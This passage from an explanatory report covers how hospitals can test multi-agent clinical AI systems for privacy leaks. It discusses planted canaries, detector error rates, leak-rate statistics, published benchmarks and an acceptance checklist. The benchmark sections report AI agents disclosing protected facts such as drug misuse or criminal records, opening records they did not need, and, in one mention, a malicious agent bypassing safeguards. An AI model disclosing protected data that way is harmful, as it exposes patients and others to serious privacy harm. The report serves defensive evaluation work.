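Neither incident arose between clinical agents, and Bettelheim's account of the risks to hospitals gives no example of a public breach that did. This lack of examples is weak evidence that no such breach has happened, because a leak between agents may never appear in the answer a physician reads. HHS's public list also covers only breaches that affect 500 or more people, so it wouldn't include a leak of one man's methadone record.

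## Testing the system for leaks before and after it goes live

A hospital has to measure its own leak rate, first with invented patients and later on the live system too.

### The procedure

1. Write the allowed set for every agent and channel before the first run, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results.
2. Create synthetic patients and plant canaries in their records.
3. Record all seven channels, including the exact text that goes to the outside model.
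4. Run every patient through the complete system, then through versions with one control switched off at a time.
5. Score the clinical result of each run alongside its leaks.
6. Have people read a sample of the passages, including some that the detector passed as clean.
7. Repeat the test after every change to a model, prompt, tool or access rule.

For their study of silent access, Lee and colleagues created patients with Synthea, a free program that simulates medical histories, and gave each canary the same format as the identifier it replaced. Where models returned their reasoning, the team also checked that no canary appeared before the model opened the record. An earlier appearance would have meant that the test was faulty.

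Planted names and numbers aren't enough for the man with pneumonia, because the most sensitive fact about him is a drug. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) plants an invented medicine, such as "Mabsartinib", in each of 100 records. A hospital could do the same, but it would also need to add the invented drug, with a QT warning, to a test version of its drug table so that the medication agent had something to find.

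Generating test patients with a model trained on the hospital's own charts is riskier. In controlled experiments, *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) found that records used to train such a generator were much easier to extract from it than other records.

For a test patient modelled on the man, the plan might look like this:

| Planted value | Where it may appear | Where it counts as a leak |
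|---|---|---|
| Invented name and record number | The chart and the physician's screen | Any agent's prompt, message or memory |
| Invented QT-lengthening drug, with its dose | The medication agent's tool outputs and its form for the physician | Messages to the treatment agent, shared memory, logs |
| Odd phrase in a counselling note | The chart | Anything an agent reads or sends |

The last row detects silent access, because an agent that opens the note fails even if it tells nobody.

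To test what a recipient might infer, which canaries can't show, the hospital can create pairs of fictional patients who differ in one fact. One might take methadone and the other sotalol, a heart drug that also lengthens the QT interval. The outside company should receive the same text for both, apart from random case numbers. If a reader can pick out the methadone patient more often than by guessing, the messages reveal the drug.

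A program can check part of the clinical result. For example, it can fail any plan that combines azithromycin with methadone without giving a reason. A pharmacist should judge the rest. The test needs to include some patients whose safe treatment depends on a protected fact, or controls that hide too much will score well.

After launch, the hospital can keep running synthetic patients through the live system, labelled so that nobody bills or treats them. It should run these tests on a schedule as well as after known changes, because an outside company may update its model without notice. Staff who already have permission to see the charts should also review a small sample of real messages. HIPAA's Security Rule already requires periodic evaluations, including when operations change.

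### What each detector catches

El Yagoubi and colleagues compared detectors on 1,000 passages from agents' records.

| Detector | What it catches | Share of leaks caught | Clean passages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for planted values | Exact copies | 8% | 0% |
| The same search, plus patterns | Also values with a recognisable format, such as record numbers | 18% | 0.2% |
| Model judge | Also facts in different words | 92.6% | 6.2% |
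| All of these together | | 93.4% | 4.8% |

The first two detectors did badly because 82% of the leaks found in the main experiment were in ordinary prose, often paraphrased. They are more useful for identifiers, which agents tend to copy exactly. When Lee and colleagues searched 22,000 answers for their canaries, exact matching flagged the same 10,383 answers as a search that also accepted partial matches.

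Model judges can miss facts that a text only implies. In one case from MedPriv-Bench, a benchmark described below, an answer left out the patient's time in prison but included a recommendation to schedule visits with parole officers. Human readers noticed the disclosure that the automated judge missed. For the man with pneumonia, "discharge before the clinic's morning dosing hours" would pose the same problem.

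### Reading the results

If a hospital tests the system on 300 different patients and finds no leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. With a true rate of *p*, the chance of finding no leaks is *(1 − p)³⁰⁰*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. In a hospital with 20,000 cases a year, a 1% rate would mean 200 leaks. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a leak.

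The test runs must be independent. Testing 30 patients' records ten times each doesn't give 300 independent runs, because a record that is easy to handle will probably pass every time. Lee and colleagues allowed for this by grouping each patient's runs when they calculated margins of error.

The calculation also assumes a perfect detector. El Yagoubi and colleagues report that theirs wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean passages and missed 7.4% of leaks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction for such errors:

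*true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)*

If the detector flags 30% of passages, the calculation is (0.30 − 0.048) / (1 − 0.048 − 0.074), which gives about 28.7%. Using the table's 6.2% false-alarm rate for the judge alone would give 27.5%.

Correcting for the detector's errors matters more as the system leaks less. If the detector flags only 6% of passages, the true leak rate is about 1.4%, and roughly four in five flags are false alarms. Even 300 clean passages should produce about 14 flags. A vendor that reports no flags from this detector should explain who reviewed them and why they were dismissed.

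The detector's error rates are also estimates. If the hospital had tested 1,000 passages and measured the detector's errors on 100 clean and 100 leaking ones, the method's 95% interval around that 28.7% would run from about 23% to 33%. More than half of the uncertainty would come from the 200 passages that people had labelled, so labelling more passages may narrow the interval more than running more tests.

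A detector that wrongly flags 4.8% of clean passages can wrongly flag a much larger share of clean runs, because a run contains many passages. If a run contains 20 clean passages and the detector's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is *1 − 0.952²⁰*, or about 63%. A hospital that counted every flagged run as a leak would fail most of its clean runs. It should have a person confirm the flags before counting a run as a leak, or measure the detector's errors on whole runs.

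Reviewers also need to read passages the leak detector didn't flag. In AgentLeak, an expert confirmed 94 of 100 detected leaks, but this kind of check can't find leaks the detector missed.

The hospital should measure the detector's error rates again whenever it tests a different model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used model judges to mark two models' answers to biology questions. The judges were much more accurate on one model's answers than the other's. When Fiedler corrected both scores with the same error rates, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A hospital could make the same mistake and conclude that a new model leaks less, when the detector is only worse at finding leaks in that model's style of writing.

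### MedPriv-Bench

Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measure privacy and clinical usefulness together in *MEDPRIV-BENCH*. They started with published case reports and had one model add invented sensitive facts, such as drug misuse, depression, homelessness or a prominent relative. A second model wrote a question that those facts would help to answer, without asking for them directly. A third wrote a discreet reference answer and a marking scheme worth five points. Two other models filtered the cases, and clinical reviewers checked 20% of those that remained.

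The benchmark has 2,938 cases, of which 738 form the test set. Without a privacy instruction, the eight models in the results table revealed at least one planted fact in 70.2% to 98.4% of their answers, depending on the model. With the instruction, the range was 54.6% to 93.2%, and usefulness changed by less than 0.2 points. The instruction lowered the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 89.0% to 61.4% but did not lower it for Qwen 3.6.

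| System | Answers with a leak | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 70.2% | 4.89 |
| With a privacy instruction | 54.6% | 4.88 |
| With the instruction and a 100-word limit | 14.8% | 4.53 |
| Med42-v2-8B, a medical model | 85.5% | 3.87 |
| After further training on discreet answers | 50.5% | 4.25 |
| With random changes to its wording | 31.3% | 3.03 |

The word limit is the most useful result for a hospital because it is easy to apply and supports the case for short, fixed messages. The training result is less reliable because the 50.5% came from the best of three training runs, and the average across all three was 57.8%.

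The leak rates depend on an automated judge, which Guan and colleagues compared with human readers on 350 answers. The judge caught 90.7% of the answers that the readers marked as leaks, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 40% of the answers in which they found no leak. Its errors differed so much between models that the benchmark's ranking of them is unreliable. In the human-checked sample, the judge found leaks in 80% of Qwen 3.6's answers and 28% of GPT-5-nano's, while the readers found leaks in 41% of each model's answers.

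The benchmark also doesn't specify who may receive each fact. Some questions come from the patient ("safest for me after surgery"), yet an answer that mentions the patient's own history counts as a leak. One reference answer for a patient who misused oxycodone advises against drugs "with high misuse potential", which could let an outsider guess the patient's history. A hospital could reuse the method of planting clinically relevant facts, but it would need to specify who may receive each one.

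### AgentCIScope

MedPriv-Bench tests single answers, while AgentCIScope (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that read from and write to 11 applications, including email, shared documents and calendars. Each of its 936 tasks has a written contract that names the protected facts, the people who must not receive them and the facts that are sufficient for the task. In one task, a recruiter's agent has to email a manager about job candidates. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra included a candidate's criminal record from a background check.

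Twelve combinations of model and agent software attempted every task five times. On the first attempt, leak rates ranged from 32.5% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. All twelve completed at least 93% of the tasks, so a high completion rate was little indication that an agent would keep data private.

One run per patient is too few to find leaks that happen only sometimes. Over five attempts, the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 5 leaked at least once rose to 46.0%. The hospital should repeat the test for some patients, but still count each patient once when it calculates the margin of error. The software around the model also matters, so the hospital should test again if it changes the agent framework. When the same Claude Opus 5 ran in OpenClaw, a different framework, it leaked in 43.6% of tasks on the first attempt.

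Agents leaked 17.1% of credit card numbers on average, compared with 76.5% of travel bookings. Canaries that look like official identifiers may therefore make a system seem safer than it is.

The rates are much higher than a hospital should expect in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues reworded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. Clinical handovers often include similar requests, so the hospital should try such wording in its own tests. AgentCIScope tests only single agents. People checked its automated judge on 50 tasks and agreed with it on 46, but all 50 came from one of the twelve combinations.

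### Two prototypes presented as compliant

*Towards a HIPAA Compliant Agentic AI System in Healthcare* (Neupane, Mittal and Rahimi, 2025) describes controls to put around a clinical model. *Agentic-AI Healthcare* (Shehab, 2025) describes a platform closer to the man's system, with separate agents for symptoms, medicines and appointments.

| | HIPAA-compliant framework, April 2025 | Agentic-AI Healthcare, October 2025 |
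|---|---|---|
| Access | Rules based on role, sensitivity, time and other attributes | Rules based on role, with patient consent |
| Text | Software removes PHI before and after the model runs | Prompts tell agents to answer in a few set fields |
| Storage and logs | Tamper-evident log of raw and cleaned outputs | Encrypted fields and a tamper-evident log |
| Outside companies | Checks for a valid business associate contract | No check described |
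| Measured | PHI removal, access decisions and speed | Nothing |

Neupane and colleagues tested the removal of protected health information (PHI) on 500 hospital discharge notes containing 2,350 invented identifiers and other details. Their combined method found 97.6% of them, which would leave about 56 undetected, but they list only three items of "residual PHI" in their results table and don't explain the difference. They also report 99.1% accuracy on 200 simulated access requests, although no whole number of correct decisions out of 200 gives that figure. They call the work preliminary and didn't measure diagnosis, treatment or messages between clinical agents.

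Some of the controls would also interfere with care. In the paper's example, the software replaces a cancer diagnosis with "[Condition]", which a medication agent couldn't check a drug against. Another control scores each session by adding up the sensitivity ratings (1 to 5) of the facts opened and multiplying the total by the number of times the session has accessed PHI. A cardiologist's session ends when the score passes 20. As written, opening five facts of the lowest sensitivity scores 25, so the medication agent would lose access before reading half of what it needs.

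Shehab's set fields are sensible because they limit the symptom agent to returning a condition, a severity and whether it needs more information, which leaves little room for other patient details. But the medication agent also writes a sentence of reasoning, which could contain anything it has read. Its prompt covers over-the-counter advice and doesn't tell it to check the patient's existing medicines, so it couldn't protect the man from azithromycin. Encryption protects stored data, but not data that an authorised agent has opened. Shehab acknowledges that the platform doesn't verify the identity of newly added agents and that a malicious one could bypass the safeguards.

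Neither paper shows that a hospital could use its system lawfully. HIPAA places duties on hospitals and their business associates, and HHS doesn't certify software as compliant. A vendor can fairly say that its product keeps an audit log or gives each agent its own identity, and that the company will sign a business associate contract, but it can't promise that the hospital has analysed its risks, set the access rules correctly or obtained consent that covers the methadone record. Neupane and colleagues describe their removal software as meeting HIPAA's expert determination standard, but they report no expert's assessment of the risk.

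A good test score doesn't establish compliance either. Guan and colleagues say that their benchmark isn't legal certification and should supplement human oversight.

### Acceptance checklist

| Evidence to ask for | Send the system back if |
|---|---|
| A map of every transfer, showing who runs each agent and model | Any recipient or subcontractor is missing |
| Signed contracts covering training, deletion and breach reports | The company may reuse prompts for its own products |
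| An allowed set for each agent and channel, approved by a clinician and the privacy officer | It says only "relevant clinical information" |
| Separate credentials for each agent, tested on a chart with known contents | Agents borrow clinicians' accounts |
| Raw test records from all seven channels | The vendor checked only final answers |
| Leak rates by recipient, with the number of independent patients and a 95% interval | The report says "no leaks" without a number of runs |
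| The detector's error rates on this system's own text, for passages and for runs | The rates come from another model or a published paper |
| Clinical results with and without each control | A control hides a fact that safe treatment needs |
| Results for paired patients, and counts of how many people match each outgoing message | Nobody tested what a recipient could infer |
| Human review of flagged and unflagged passages | Reviewers saw only the flags |
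| Proof that deletion works in memory, files, search indexes and restored backups | A deleted canary turns up again |
| A sample log and a rehearsed leak investigation | The log contains clinical details, or can't show which agent read what |
| A schedule for repeat tests, and a named person who can switch off each agent | A model or prompt can change without a new test |
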